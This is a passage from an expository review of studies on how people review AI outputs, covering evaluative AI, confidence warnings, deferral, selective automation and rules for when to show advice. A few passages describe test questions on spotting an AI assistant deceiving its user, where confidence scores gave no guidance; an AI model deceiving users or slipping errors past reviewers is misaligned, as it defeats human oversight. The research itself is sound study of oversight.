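| Evidence behind two buttons | 91 | 0.230 | 52 | 1.59 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154). The experiment was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed small ones. Judging by the spread of scores, the true average for evaluative AI could be anywhere from about 0.01 better to 0.07 worse than the average for unaided people, so a large benefit in this task is unlikely.

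Of the 91 people with buttons, 57 (63%) opened the evidence on both sides for all four strangers. The other 34 skipped at least some of it, despite the bonus. The 63% is close to the two-thirds in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where people checking claims relied less on the AI's advice when they had used the source documents. That lower reliance may be partly due to which people chose to open documents, or to which claims made them want to check.

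Kornowicz also asked participants to describe how they had made their estimates. Those without AI named about three of the 20 facts on average, and those with evaluative AI named about half as many. The drop was significant in every group that had help from the AI. Kornowicz suggests that people had left some of the thinking to the AI. They may also have named fewer facts because they wrote about the AI instead, as about half of those with evaluative AI mentioned it in their descriptions. If they did consider fewer facts, that is a bad sign for independence, because a reviewer who considers fewer facts is less likely to notice what the AI has overlooked. The AI's evidence would then have narrowed people's attention, whereas Miller had hoped that such evidence would broaden it.

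### Why the two experiments may differ

The AI was wrong about half of the houses, which favors a design that makes people less inclined to follow it. Le and colleagues' participants who saw evidence for every price range were right about 21 percentage points more often than the recommendation group when the AI was wrong, and 7 points less often when it was right. If these rates stayed the same, people would do equally well with either design when the AI was right in about 76% of cases, and better with the recommendation when the AI was more accurate than that.

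Kornowicz's AI correctly classified 15 of the 20 people in his sample (75%). Even if his participants had behaved exactly like those in the house-price study, evaluative AI would have done no better than a recommendation, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. They also show why an organisation can't use an experiment with an unusually high share of AI errors to determine which design will produce the most right answers at work, although such an experiment is a sensible way to study over-reliance.

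The AI in Kornowicz's study was also only slightly more accurate than unaided participants. Its Brier score was 0.178, compared with their 0.200, and 27 of those 62 participants scored better than the AI. No way of presenting its output was likely to improve participants' estimates by much.

The number of options also matters. When the only question is whether an income is above or below the median, any evidence for one answer is evidence against the other, so the two buttons divide one list in half. With three price ranges, or the seven diagnoses in Miller's example, a reviewer can learn something new by looking at another option. For instance, they might see that the evidence for a "low" price is nearly as strong as the evidence for a "medium" one.

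The buttons are a less convincing explanation. Kornowicz notes that the house-price study showed the evidence for one price range by default, whereas his own participants had to request any evidence they wanted to see. But another group in his experiment saw all the evidence at once, and its score of 0.185 was not significantly better than the unaided group's either.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) again compared evaluative AI with a recommendation and with no AI. The 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a text and picked out the words that supported their answer. One group explored the evidence and the AI's uncertainty without a recommendation, while another received a recommendation and could also explore alternative interpretations. The study measured how well people told texts with the theme from texts without it (sensitivity) separately from how readily they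 answered yes.

The distinction matters because a design can change the kind of errors people make without changing how good they are at the task. A reviewer who finds 80% of the themes and wrongly reports 20% of the absent ones has about the same sensitivity as one who finds 90% and wrongly reports 34%, but the second says yes more readily. Two designs can therefore look equivalent on performance while one makes people more likely to give a particular answer. If the AI is biased towards the same answer, reviewers using that design will make the same errors as the AI more often.

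### A risk graph in a children's clinic

Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) follows a Norwegian team over 18 months as it develops an AI that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The diagnosis depends on subtle movements that only specially trained clinicians can recognise. Three such clinicians tried the system on nine infants.

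The hospital allowed the team to show the AI's estimate only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, so the clinicians always formed their own opinion first. Because they also saw the AI's overall risk score, this was not evaluative AI in Miller's strict sense, but the researchers use his idea to explain which information the clinicians found useful.

At first the system showed only the risk score. The clinicians were slightly worried about the second infant, but the AI gave a risk of 1%. One of them, Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video. The developers, who had expected questions about how the model worked, then watched the three clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying the same ten seconds of video until they all saw the same thing.

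The team responded with a graph showing the AI's risk estimate for every five seconds of the video. For the third infant, the estimate was low for most of the video but higher at the end. The clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds, saw a clenched fist and decided that it meant little without other signs. With the graph, they could find evidence against their conclusion and judge it for themselves.

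The clinicians and the AI seriously disagreed only about the eighth infant. The clinicians had concluded that the risk was low, and the AI put it at 76%. Hanne responded, "My first thought is: what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did an additional assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to keep a closer watch.

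That was a reasonable use of a second opinion, but nobody knows whether it was correct, because the study did not measure accuracy or report which infants turned out to have the condition. Nine in ten infants in the screening programme don't have it, so some high scores will be false alarms. Sporsem and colleagues also warn of an illusion of understanding. A clinician who finds a clenched fist in the part of the video that the AI marked as risky may conclude that the AI reacted to the fist, although the graph doesn't show what it reacted to. Clinicians who think that the AI reasons as they do may trust it too much, and when its result differs from theirs, they may look for the mistake only in their own work.

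### The AI's two likeliest answers

A simpler way to present alternatives is to show the AI's first and second choices with a short argument for each. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Their questions covered a much wider range than those in the other experiments, including reading comprehension, graduate-level science, facts that require a web search, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user.

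The researchers used this form of help only for questions on which the AI had low confidence. On the 122 questions in the final test, individual participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% without the suggestions to 38.3% with them. The AI alone was right on 37.7%. Three people answered each question, and the accuracy of their majority answer rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%. Both groups could use the internet and other AI tools, so the people without suggestions may still have had AI help.

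| | AI's first choice right (46 questions) | AI's first choice wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without suggestions | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy with two suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Gain | 17.4 points | 5.3 points (not significant) |

About two-thirds of the overall gain came from the 46 questions the AI got right. People mostly adopted correct suggestions and only occasionally caught errors they would otherwise have missed. The error correlation calculated from these figures rises from 0.26 to 0.36.

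Xu and colleagues conclude that the suggestions caused over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, participants adopted its suggestion 61% of the time, and those who did were right less often than those who rejected it. By Jain and colleagues' stricter standard, however, there was no over-reliance, because people with suggestions did at least as well when the AI was wrong as people without them. The gap between the two gains might also be chance, since the group with suggestions had only 46 people. It is safer to conclude that a second suggestion did not make people good at detecting the AI's mistakes.

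The suggestions helped most when they gave people something specific to check. On questions about long stories, for instance, individual accuracy rose from 35% to 54%, apparently because readers could use a proposed answer to work out which passage to look for. The suggestions helped least on tedious questions, where people could have found the answer alone with care but accepted a wrong suggestion to save effort.

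The 17 questions about deception asked whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Participants saw arguments for the two most likely answers, which here were yes and no, so they saw both sides. Individual accuracy on these questions rose from 51% to 69%, but the AI alone answered 14 of the 17 (82%) correctly. The result is fragile because there were so few questions, and it contrasts with the debate in the Google DeepMind study, where showing both sides did not help fact-checkers.

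Xu and colleagues found that participants shown two answers tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even when the second was correct. This happened especially with science questions and a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. The order worked as a recommendation, much as the position of a fingerprint candidate can. The experiment did not include a version that shuffled the answers.

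## Confidence shown only when it is low

Xu and colleagues gave people the AI's two most likely answers only on questions where its confidence was low. Designers can also use low confidence as a trigger in simpler ways. A low-confidence warning always shows the AI's answer but adds the confidence score only when it falls below a cut-off. With a deferral notice, the reviewer learns that the AI is unsure but doesn't see its answer. Under selective automation, the AI's high-confidence answers stand without review, and a person who can see the AI's answer decides the rest.

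| Rule | When the AI is confident | When the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence warning | The reviewer sees the answer | The reviewer sees the answer and the low score |
| Deferral notice | The reviewer sees the answer, or the system decides the case itself | The reviewer sees a notice and no answer |
| Selective automation | The system decides the case itself | The reviewer sees the answer and the score |

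All of these rules steer reviewers towards the cases the AI is most likely to have got wrong. But an AI also makes some errors with high confidence, and each rule can make it less likely that anyone will notice them.

### What a missing warning reveals

Suppose an AI with calibrated confidence assesses 1,000 cases. On 800 of them its confidence is 95%, so it is right on 760 and wrong on 40. On the other 200 its confidence is 60%, so it is right on 120 and wrong on 80. Its overall accuracy is 88%.

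A reviewer who knows only this overall record should give every answer an 88% chance of being right. If the system starts to flag the 200 uncertain cases, the reviewer also learns something about the other 800. An answer without a flag is now 95% likely to be right, even though it looks the same on the screen as before.

It therefore takes more evidence to overrule an unflagged answer. A chance of 88% means odds of about 7 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1. Suppose a fact-checker finds a source that favours the opposite verdict by 10 to 1. Without flags, the AI's verdict now has a 42% chance of being right, and the fact-checker overrules it. With flags, an unflagged verdict still has a 66% chance, and the fact-checker correctly lets it stand. But in about a third of such cases the verdict is wrong, and the fact-checker lets through an error that they would have caught without flags.

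Now suppose that reviewers without flags catch half of the AI's errors, regardless of its confidence. They miss 60 of the 120, including 20 on cases the system would not have flagged. With flags, they work harder on the flagged cases and relax on the others, so they catch three quarters of the flagged errors and a quarter of the unflagged ones. They miss 20 flagged errors and 30 unflagged ones. Missed errors fall from 6% to 5% of all cases, but the share of them that are unflagged rises from a third to 60%.

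Even if the reviewers stopped checking unflagged cases, they would miss 60 errors, the same number as before. The arrangement would then be selective automation, but the organisation would still believe that a person was checking every case.

Showing confidence only when it is low also hides differences among the higher scores. With a cut-off of 70%, an unflagged answer may have a confidence of 71% or 99%, and the reviewer cannot tell which. A perfect reasoner would lose nothing by seeing every score, so the case for hiding high ones has to be psychological. Perhaps reviewers check less when they see "99%" than when they see no score.

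### The closest test of a low-confidence warning

No experiment appears to have directly compared showing a confidence score only when it falls below a cut-off with showing it always or never. The closest study is *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), which used expressions of doubt instead of scores.

In the task, a person describes puzzle pieces to an AI, which picks them out and places them where the person can't see. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges and decided whether to accept each choice. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. One group saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely. Two other groups saw the same descriptions, some with an expression of doubt added. For one of these groups, the researchers added doubt only to about half of the wrong choices. For the other, doubt appeared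 whenever the AI's own estimates were widely spread over several pieces.

The table shows how often participants accepted the AI's choice. In each cell, the first figure is for the group that didn't see the AI's doubts, and the second is for the group that did.

| The AI's choice | Researchers placed the doubts | The AI's own uncertainty placed them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with doubt | 59% → 34% | 57% → 41% |
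| Wrong, without doubt | 51% → 37% | 56% → 62% |
| Right, with doubt | None | 87% → 49% |
| Right, without doubt | 79% → 74% | 69% → 72% |

The rise in acceptance of unmarked errors from 56% to 62% is consistent with people being reassured when no doubt is shown, but it was not statistically significant. When the researchers chose where to place the doubts, acceptance of these errors fell instead, perhaps because seeing some doubts made participants more careful in general. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether people relax when a warning is absent.

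The study does show that the effect of warnings depends heavily on where they are placed. When the researchers placed them, people became much better at telling right choices from wrong ones, but no real system could place them that way because it would need to know the answers. When the warnings came from the AI's own uncertainty, 69% fell on wrong choices. Random placement would have done nearly as well, since about 64% of all the choices were wrong.

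### Announcing doubt and hiding the answer

Motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti take far more pictures than scientists can look through, and about seven in ten contain no animal. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used an AI to sort such pictures and defer about 1% of them to people. It deferred a picture when its score fell in a range where people had been more reliable. The AI was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

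The researchers then asked 198 people to judge 80 deferred pictures, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. Everyone saw 20 pictures with each of four messages. The figures marked "about" are calculated from averages in the paper.

| Message with the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | About 56.5% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | About 59% |

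A deferral notice alone gave the best results. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they took the notice as a sign that the picture was difficult, but the researchers did not record how long people looked.

Compared with no message, seeing the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on pictures the AI had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on pictures it had misclassified, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. The gain was smaller than the loss because people already tended to agree with the AI when it was right, which left fewer answers for the prediction to change. The formula for error correlation gives an r of about 0.16 with no message and about 0.30 with the prediction.

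The harm from showing the prediction depends on how often the AI is wrong. At these rates, showing it would neither help nor hurt if the AI were right on 63% of the deferred pictures. In the full set the AI is right on 57.7% of them, so the loss would be about 0.7 points instead of the 1.8 in the experiment. Hiding the prediction still looks like the better choice, but with a smaller benefit than the experiment suggests.

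The published averages also imply that the notice helped only on pictures that the AI had classified correctly. Accuracy on those pictures was about 70% across the two messages with a notice, compared with 66% without any message. Accuracy on pictures the AI had got wrong stayed close to 50%. The notice seems to have made people more careful without helping them on the pictures the AI got wrong, some of which may be too hard for anyone.

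A notice may also lose its effect with use. Participants didn't know that the AI had deferred all 80 pictures, so the notice stood out against the pictures without it. In the workflow that Bondi and colleagues describe, people see only deferred pictures, so every picture would carry the notice. A notice can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made significantly more false-negative errors when they knew that the AI had abstained.

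### Explanations that change with confidence

A system can also always show its answer and confidence score but vary the explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with two sets of 50 product reviews, which people classified as positive or negative, and 20 logic questions from the law-school admission test. The AI gave reasons only for its own answer when its confidence was high, and added reasons for the next most likely answer when its confidence was low. For the reviews, the cut-off was the median confidence, about 89%, so half of them came with reasons for both answers.

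People who saw these adaptive explanations agreed with the AI less often on low-confidence cases than people who always saw a one-sided explanation, as intended. But they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the answer and its score. Showing the answer and score alone had raised accuracy on the beer reviews from 82% to 89%.

Bansal and colleagues give two possible reasons. People still had to spot the AI's confident errors, and when they disagreed with an uncertain answer, they had to be right. For the reviews, the second reason is probably more important, because seven of the AI's eight errors in each set were below the cut-off. Catching the one confident error could have added at most two percentage points to accuracy.

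Below the cut-off, the AI was right on 18 reviews and wrong on seven. A reader who disagrees more often when confidence is low, but can't tell which answers are wrong, therefore rejects 18 right answers for every seven errors caught. Explaining both sides can make a reader more sceptical, but that only helps if the reader can also tell which answers to doubt.

### Choosing a rule from a single curve

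A designer can hide, show or blur confidence in endlessly many ways, so it is impossible to test every possible rule on people. In their fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues look for a way to avoid testing them all. They define V(x) as the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's calibrated probability x that the statement is true. The AI is confident when x is near 0 or 1 and unsure when x is near 0.5.

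Their method assumes that only x matters, not the wording or the mix of cases behind it. A message of "70%" must have the same effect whether it stands for statements that the AI puts at exactly 70% or for an even mix of statements at 50% and 90%. If this holds, one experiment in which people see every probability is enough to predict how they would do under rules that nobody has tried. Writing θ for the AI's probability on a given statement and E for the average over all statements,

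accuracy with every probability shown = E[V(θ)],

accuracy with no probability shown = V(E[θ]).

The comparison depends on the shape of V. If V is convex, meaning that its curve sags in the middle, replacing different probabilities with their average never helps. For example, people in the study were right 73% of the time when they saw a probability of 24% and 79% of the time when they saw 81%, an average of 76%. If they had seen the midpoint, 52.5%, in both cases, they would have been right only about 63% of the time.

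Partial disclosure can be best with other shapes. If people make especially poor use of the AI's most extreme probabilities, the best rule may be to show moderate probabilities exactly and blur the extremes, which is close to a low-confidence warning. If seeing the AI's probability makes people work much less, the best rule may be to show the extremes and blur the moderate values. Reduced effort is therefore a weaker argument for hiding high scores than it first appears.

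To decide which cases to automate, the designer compares V(x) with the accuracy of the AI alone, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best achievable accuracy at each point is

W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Person who sees it is right | AI alone is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% | AI |
| 50% | 62% | 50% | Person |
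| 57% | 64% | 57% | Person |
| 81% | 79% | 81% | AI |

People who could see the AI's probability did worse than the AI whenever that probability was below 33% or above 69%. A perfect reasoner would never do worse, because they could always copy the AI. The best policy is therefore to let the AI judge those statements alone and show people the exact probability on the rest.

The method optimises V, which here measures right answers, whether or not the reviewer reached them independently. The best rule changes with the goal. When Agarwal and colleagues recalculated it for a designer who only wants people to follow the AI, the best screen hid the degree of confidence and showed just "probably true" or "probably false".

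### Testing the curve's predictions

Agarwal and colleagues estimated V from 1,501 people who each checked 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of them true. The AI, GPT-4o, had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning another $20.

In a second experiment, another 2,000 people each checked eight statements under each of five policies. For policies with automation, accuracy includes the statements that the AI decided alone.

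| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything with the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything with a three-level "stoplight" | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |

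The AI alone would have scored 73.3%, so people improved accuracy by handling the uncertain statements. Showing them the AI's probability on those statements barely helped because V is fairly flat in that range, which means it makes little difference whether someone sees 45%, 60% or only the average. Selective automation could therefore hide the AI's answer from reviewers with almost no loss of accuracy, and this would reduce the AI's influence on their judgments.

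The stoplight result also suggests how well a low-confidence warning would work. Suppose the warning appears when the AI's probability is between 40% and 68%, the stoplight's middle band. It would differ from the stoplight only in showing exact probabilities within that band, so its predicted accuracy must lie between 73.2% and 73.5%. This implies that hiding the high scores would hardly affect accuracy. However, the prediction doesn't account for how people would interpret a blank space, because the stoplight group saw an explicit "81%" on statements that the AI considered likely to be true.

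Being asked to review a case is a similar clue. Agarwal and colleagues consider a system that automatically accepts statements with a probability above 58% and sends the rest to people without showing the probability. Anyone who understands this rule knows that the remaining statements are less likely to be true than usual. They predict that people would get 65.3% of these statements right if they took this into account and 61.2% if they judged as before. They did not test this prediction, and in their experiments the screen always displayed the relevant average.

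The method's largest error was for people who worked without the AI's probability. They did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because the cases the AI is confident about are also somewhat easier for people. This violates the assumption that only x matters, but not by enough to change which policies came out best.

### Less checking where the AI is confident

The drop in effort that Agarwal and colleagues found occurred mostly when the AI was confident. The table compares people who saw the probability with people who did not.

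| AI's probability that the statement is true | Change in time per statement | Change in use of outside sources |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −7.4 points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 second | −2.9 points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −10.6 points |

This pattern favours showing the AI's probability only on uncertain cases, where people kept working almost as hard. The lost effort on other cases did limited damage, however. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people's own findings became less accurate mainly on statements to which the AI gave a probability below 25%, where accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

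People's overconfidence in their own research hurt accuracy more than their reduced effort did. Statements that participants called certainly false were true 29% of the time, and those they called certainly true were false 16% of the time. In the researchers' model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, gave their own reading roughly the right weight and the AI's too little.

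A reviewer who resists the AI may not be exercising independent judgment. Many of these participants resisted good advice because they overrated their own research. Automation helped in this experiment partly by keeping such people away from cases they would have gotten wrong.

### How a displayed score changes people's own confidence

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 208 people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The difference was small but statistically clear. It may be partly because the claims the AI was less certain about also seemed harder to participants.

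Such a shift could matter because people who are less sure of themselves rely more on the AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used visual reasoning puzzles, people adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own first answer and 36% when they were most confident. With the Serengeti pictures, Bondi and colleagues found that seeing a prediction increased agreement with the AI by 11.6 percentage points when people were unsure of their judgments and by 4.5 points when they were confident.

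A low score beside an answer gives the reviewer a reason to distrust the answer, but it may also make the reviewer less confident in their own judgment and so more willing to accept it. A deferral notice avoids this problem because there is no answer to accept.

There is little evidence from professionals. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 radiologists, oncologists and other health professionals diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was about 81% accurate. When the AI displayed a confidence below 90%, participants trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when it displayed no score. This is consistent with low scores prompting more care, but the images with low scores were probably also harder.

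Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high scores reduced accuracy by 1.5 points, which they attribute to over-reliance. This result is doubtful because their table marks that drop as statistically significant but not the much larger drop of 8.7 points for low scores, which suggests a mistake in the figures. All participants also went through the stages in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have affected the comparison.

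Most people do not notice when an AI's confidence scores are too high. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants who worked with an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Their rate of misuse, meaning reliance on wrong advice, was 41%, compared with 28% for people whose AI was well calibrated. An overconfident AI's inflated scores stay above the cut-off for a low-confidence warning, so when its advice is wrong, the reviewer gets neither a warning nor a score to question.

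Some designers might exaggerate confidence to get people to follow good advice more often. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that reporting probabilities above 75% as 100%, and those below 32% as 0%, would seem to raise accuracy to 74.7%. But once people learned what the exaggerated numbers meant, accuracy would drop to 73.3%, slightly worse than with honest numbers.

### Errors made with high confidence

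Even well-calibrated scores can be useless for deciding which answers to check. An AI that is right 88% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 88% is perfectly calibrated, but no cut-off can separate its errors from its right answers. Researchers measure this separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

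In the example with 1,000 cases, AUROC is about 0.77. Real systems can score much lower. Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 how likely each puzzle piece was to be the one the person meant. Its average confidence in the piece it chose was 55%, close to its accuracy of 53%, but its AUROC was only 0.65. On the harder exchanges that participants saw, its AUROC was 0.5.

The same study shows how a confident error can arise. When the researchers surrounded the right piece with similar ones, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the AI's stated uncertainty barely changed. On many turns, the AI shifted its highest probability from the right piece to a single look-alike instead of spreading it over several. A low-confidence warning would seldom have appeared on such errors, and a person who had described the piece too loosely might not notice them either.

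Xu and colleagues found the same limit on a much wider range of questions. They let the AI decide when its confidence was high and used people's unaided majority answer on some of the rest. This raised accuracy on 952 questions from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them could have reached about 78%. On questions about whether an AI assistant was being deceptive, the confidence scores had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. In two of the three sets of these questions, people's errors also overlapped less with the AI's than elsewhere, so the scores gave no guidance where a human check could have helped most.

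When an AI is more accurate, a larger share of its errors can go unreviewed. Agarwal and colleagues applied their curve to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, it was right on 86.4% of statements, and the best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. Human review would then raise accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

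The AI is between 50% and 69% likely to be right on any statement that this policy sends to a person. From that range, one can estimate that people would never see roughly 15% to 47% of GPT-4o's errors and 49% to 68% of Sol's. Some of Sol's apparent errors are not real, since the researchers checked 20 of them and found that the official label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Still, an organisation that wanted to know how often Sol was confidently wrong would have to send people some of its confident cases too, ideally chosen at random and without showing them Sol's answer.

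## Rules that decide case by case whether to advise

An AI's confidence indicates how likely its answer is to be right, but not whether seeing the answer would help the reviewer. The reviewer may already know the answer when the AI's confidence is high, and may be no more likely than the AI to get it right when that confidence is low. A more direct rule is to estimate how well the reviewer would do with and without the AI's output, and to show the output only where it should help.

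Suppose people sort emails into fraudulent and legitimate, and an AI can show them its verdict. The emails fall into four equally common kinds.

| Kind of email | Reviewer's error rate alone | Error rate with the AI's verdict | Effect of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 5% | 5% | None |
| Hard for the reviewer, easy for the AI | 40% | 15% | 25 points better |
| Easy for the reviewer, hard for the AI | 10% | 25% | 15 points worse |
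| Hard for both | 45% | 50% | 5 points worse |

Reviewers who never see the verdict are wrong on 25% of emails, and those who always see it are wrong on about 24%. Those who see it only on the second kind of email are wrong on about 19%. A rule that offers help whenever an email is hard for the AI has the highest error rate, 30%, because the AI's help is bad on those emails.

The opposite rule, which shows only confident verdicts, does as well as the best rule here. But half of the verdicts it shows are on emails that the reviewer finds easy, which matters if reading each verdict takes time or attention. The rule would also do harm if the AI were confidently wrong about emails that people judge well.

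### The value of showing the output

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, work out the best rule of this kind. Let x be what the system knows about a case before it decides whether to show the AI's output. The reviewer's expected loss is r₀(x) without the output and r₁(x) with it. If every mistake is equally bad, the loss is simply the chance of a mistake. The value of information is the difference:

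VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x).

The value is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 for the second kind of email and −0.15 for the third. It can be negative because it reflects how people actually use the output. It also depends on the whole case, whereas the curve V(x) that Agarwal and colleagues estimated depends only on the AI's probability.

Suppose the system may show its output on at most a share B of cases. The average loss under any rule is

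(average loss if the output never appears) − (average of VoI(x), counting hidden cases as zero).

Each disclosure therefore lowers the total loss by its own VoI, and the best rule spends the budget on the cases with the highest positive values. It shows the output when VoI(x) is at least

λ = max{0, q},

where q is the value that only a share B of cases exceed. A smaller budget means a higher threshold. The threshold never falls below zero, so a generous budget may go partly unspent. With a budget of 50%, the best rule for the four kinds of email would still show the verdict on only 25% of them. A rule based on uncertainty has no such stopping point. It ranks cases from hardest to easiest and keeps going until the budget runs out.

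### Estimating the benefit from different people

No one can judge the same email for the first time both with and without the AI's verdict, so VoI cannot be observed directly. Giacchetta and colleagues estimate it by comparing different people. For the email task, they used an earlier study in which 300 participants each judged 20 emails from a set of 1,000. Participants were randomly assigned to work either unaided or with an AI's prediction, which gives roughly three judgments per email in each condition. A separate model for each condition is then trained to predict from an email's text how often people will misjudge it, and the difference between the two predictions is the estimated VoI.

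This works only if the two groups of people are alike. Random assignment makes them comparable in the email task. In a second task, in which people identified objects in noisy photographs, the unaided and assisted judgments came from separate studies. To check whether the groups were alike, the researchers looked at assisted participants who were given a list of all 16 possible categories, which provides no information. These participants were right 77.1% of the time, and unaided participants were right 76.5% of the time on the same images. The groups were probably similar, though this check can't prove it.

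The resulting rule fits an average reviewer, so a fraud investigator who rarely needs help would get advice on the same emails as a beginner.

The researchers also estimate errors separately for each possible correct answer, because advice can reduce one kind of mistake and increase another. Suppose people alone miss 40% of a certain type of fraudulent email and wrongly flag 10% of similar legitimate ones. With the AI's advice, they miss 20% and wrongly flag 30%. If such an email has a 70% chance of being fraudulent, the advice lowers the expected error from 31% (0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10%) to 23%, so it is worth showing. If the chance of fraud is only 30%, the advice raises the expected error from 19% to 27%, so it is worth hiding.

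A rule that relies on bad estimates can do more harm than never showing advice. Suppose advice lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points on every email, but the estimates of its effect are 10 points too high on half of the emails and 10 points too low on the rest. Advice then appears to raise accuracy by 7 points on half of the emails. The rule shows advice on those, and overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points. The errors don't cancel out because the rule shows advice only where the estimate is too high.

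Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on this damage. If the rule shows the output on a share b of cases and the typical (root-mean-square) error of its estimates is e, then

extra loss compared with silence ≤ e·√b − λb.

If the estimation error is 0.1 and the rule shows output on 25% of cases, a threshold of zero could add up to 5 percentage points of error. A threshold of 0.2 lowers that limit to zero, so the rule can't do worse than showing no output. Requiring a large predicted benefit therefore protects against bad estimates, but in practice nobody knows the exact estimation error, because nobody observes the true values.

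### Emails and noisy photographs

The researchers tested the learned rule on cases it had not seen in training, using people's recorded answers with and without help.

| | Emails | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Help never shown | 79% right | 77% right |
| Help always shown | 76% right | 85% right |
| Learned rule at its best | 81% right | 86% right |
| Budget at which it did best | 30% of cases | 90% of cases |

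The emails are the more interesting test because the AI's help did harm on average. A rule that showed the help on the most uncertain emails never did better than showing no help, and its accuracy fell steadily to 76% as the budget grew. The learned rule never showed help on more than about 53% of the emails, however large the budget. But with large budgets its accuracy was about 78%, slightly lower than with no help, which is the kind of failure the theory allows.

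The 2-point gain is fragile. It amounts to about four of the 200 test emails, and the 30% budget was the best of nine tried on those same emails. The published error bars come from training the models five times, so they don't account for which emails happened to be in the test set.

The composition of the test sets also suggests that the rule was better at finding useful disclosures for photographs than for emails. With the 30% budget, earlier participants had done better with help on 40% of the emails the rule selected, compared with 32% of all emails. For photographs, the figures were 25% and 13%. Each email had only about three judgments per condition, so there was little data to train the rule on, and the record of which emails benefited from help is noisy.

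### Advice chosen by a machine or requested by people

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two live studies, with 272 people judging emails and 273 judging photographs. Each person judged 20 items. The AI's help was a verdict on an email or a short list of likely categories for a photograph. For some participants, the learned rule decided when help appeared. Others could request it, up to 6 times in one version and 14 in another.

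| | Emails, requested | Emails, machine-chosen | Photographs, requested | Photographs, machine-chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | 82% | 77% | 80% |
| Advice followed | 96% | 85% | 93% | 91% |
| Items with help, lower limit | 3.9 | 5 | 3.7 | 6 |
| Items with help, higher limit | 6.4 | 9 | 6.0 | 14 |

Machine-chosen help led to significantly better accuracy than help people had to ask for on the photographs, but not on the emails. The machine also gave help on more items, and help with photographs is usually good, so the photograph result doesn't show that the machine chose better. People who had to ask made far fewer requests than they were allowed, partly because the bonus rules favoured asking less. The live studies had no group without help, and no group given the same amount of help on random items, which would have separated the effect of the choice of items from the effect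 of the amount of help.

People's requests for help often didn't match the rule's choices. With the lower limit, the rule also chose 31% of the emails on which people requested help. Random requests would have matched 25% of the time, since the rule chose 5 of every 20 emails. With the higher limit, the overlap was 56%, compared with 45% for random requests. The overlap for the photographs was also only moderately above chance.

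In the email task, people followed advice significantly more often when they had requested it (96% of the time) than when the machine had chosen to give it (85%). The researchers recorded no first answer, so "followed" means only that the final answer matched the AI's. People who request help are also likely to be unsure, which makes them readier to accept it. The gap therefore doesn't prove that asking makes advice more persuasive.

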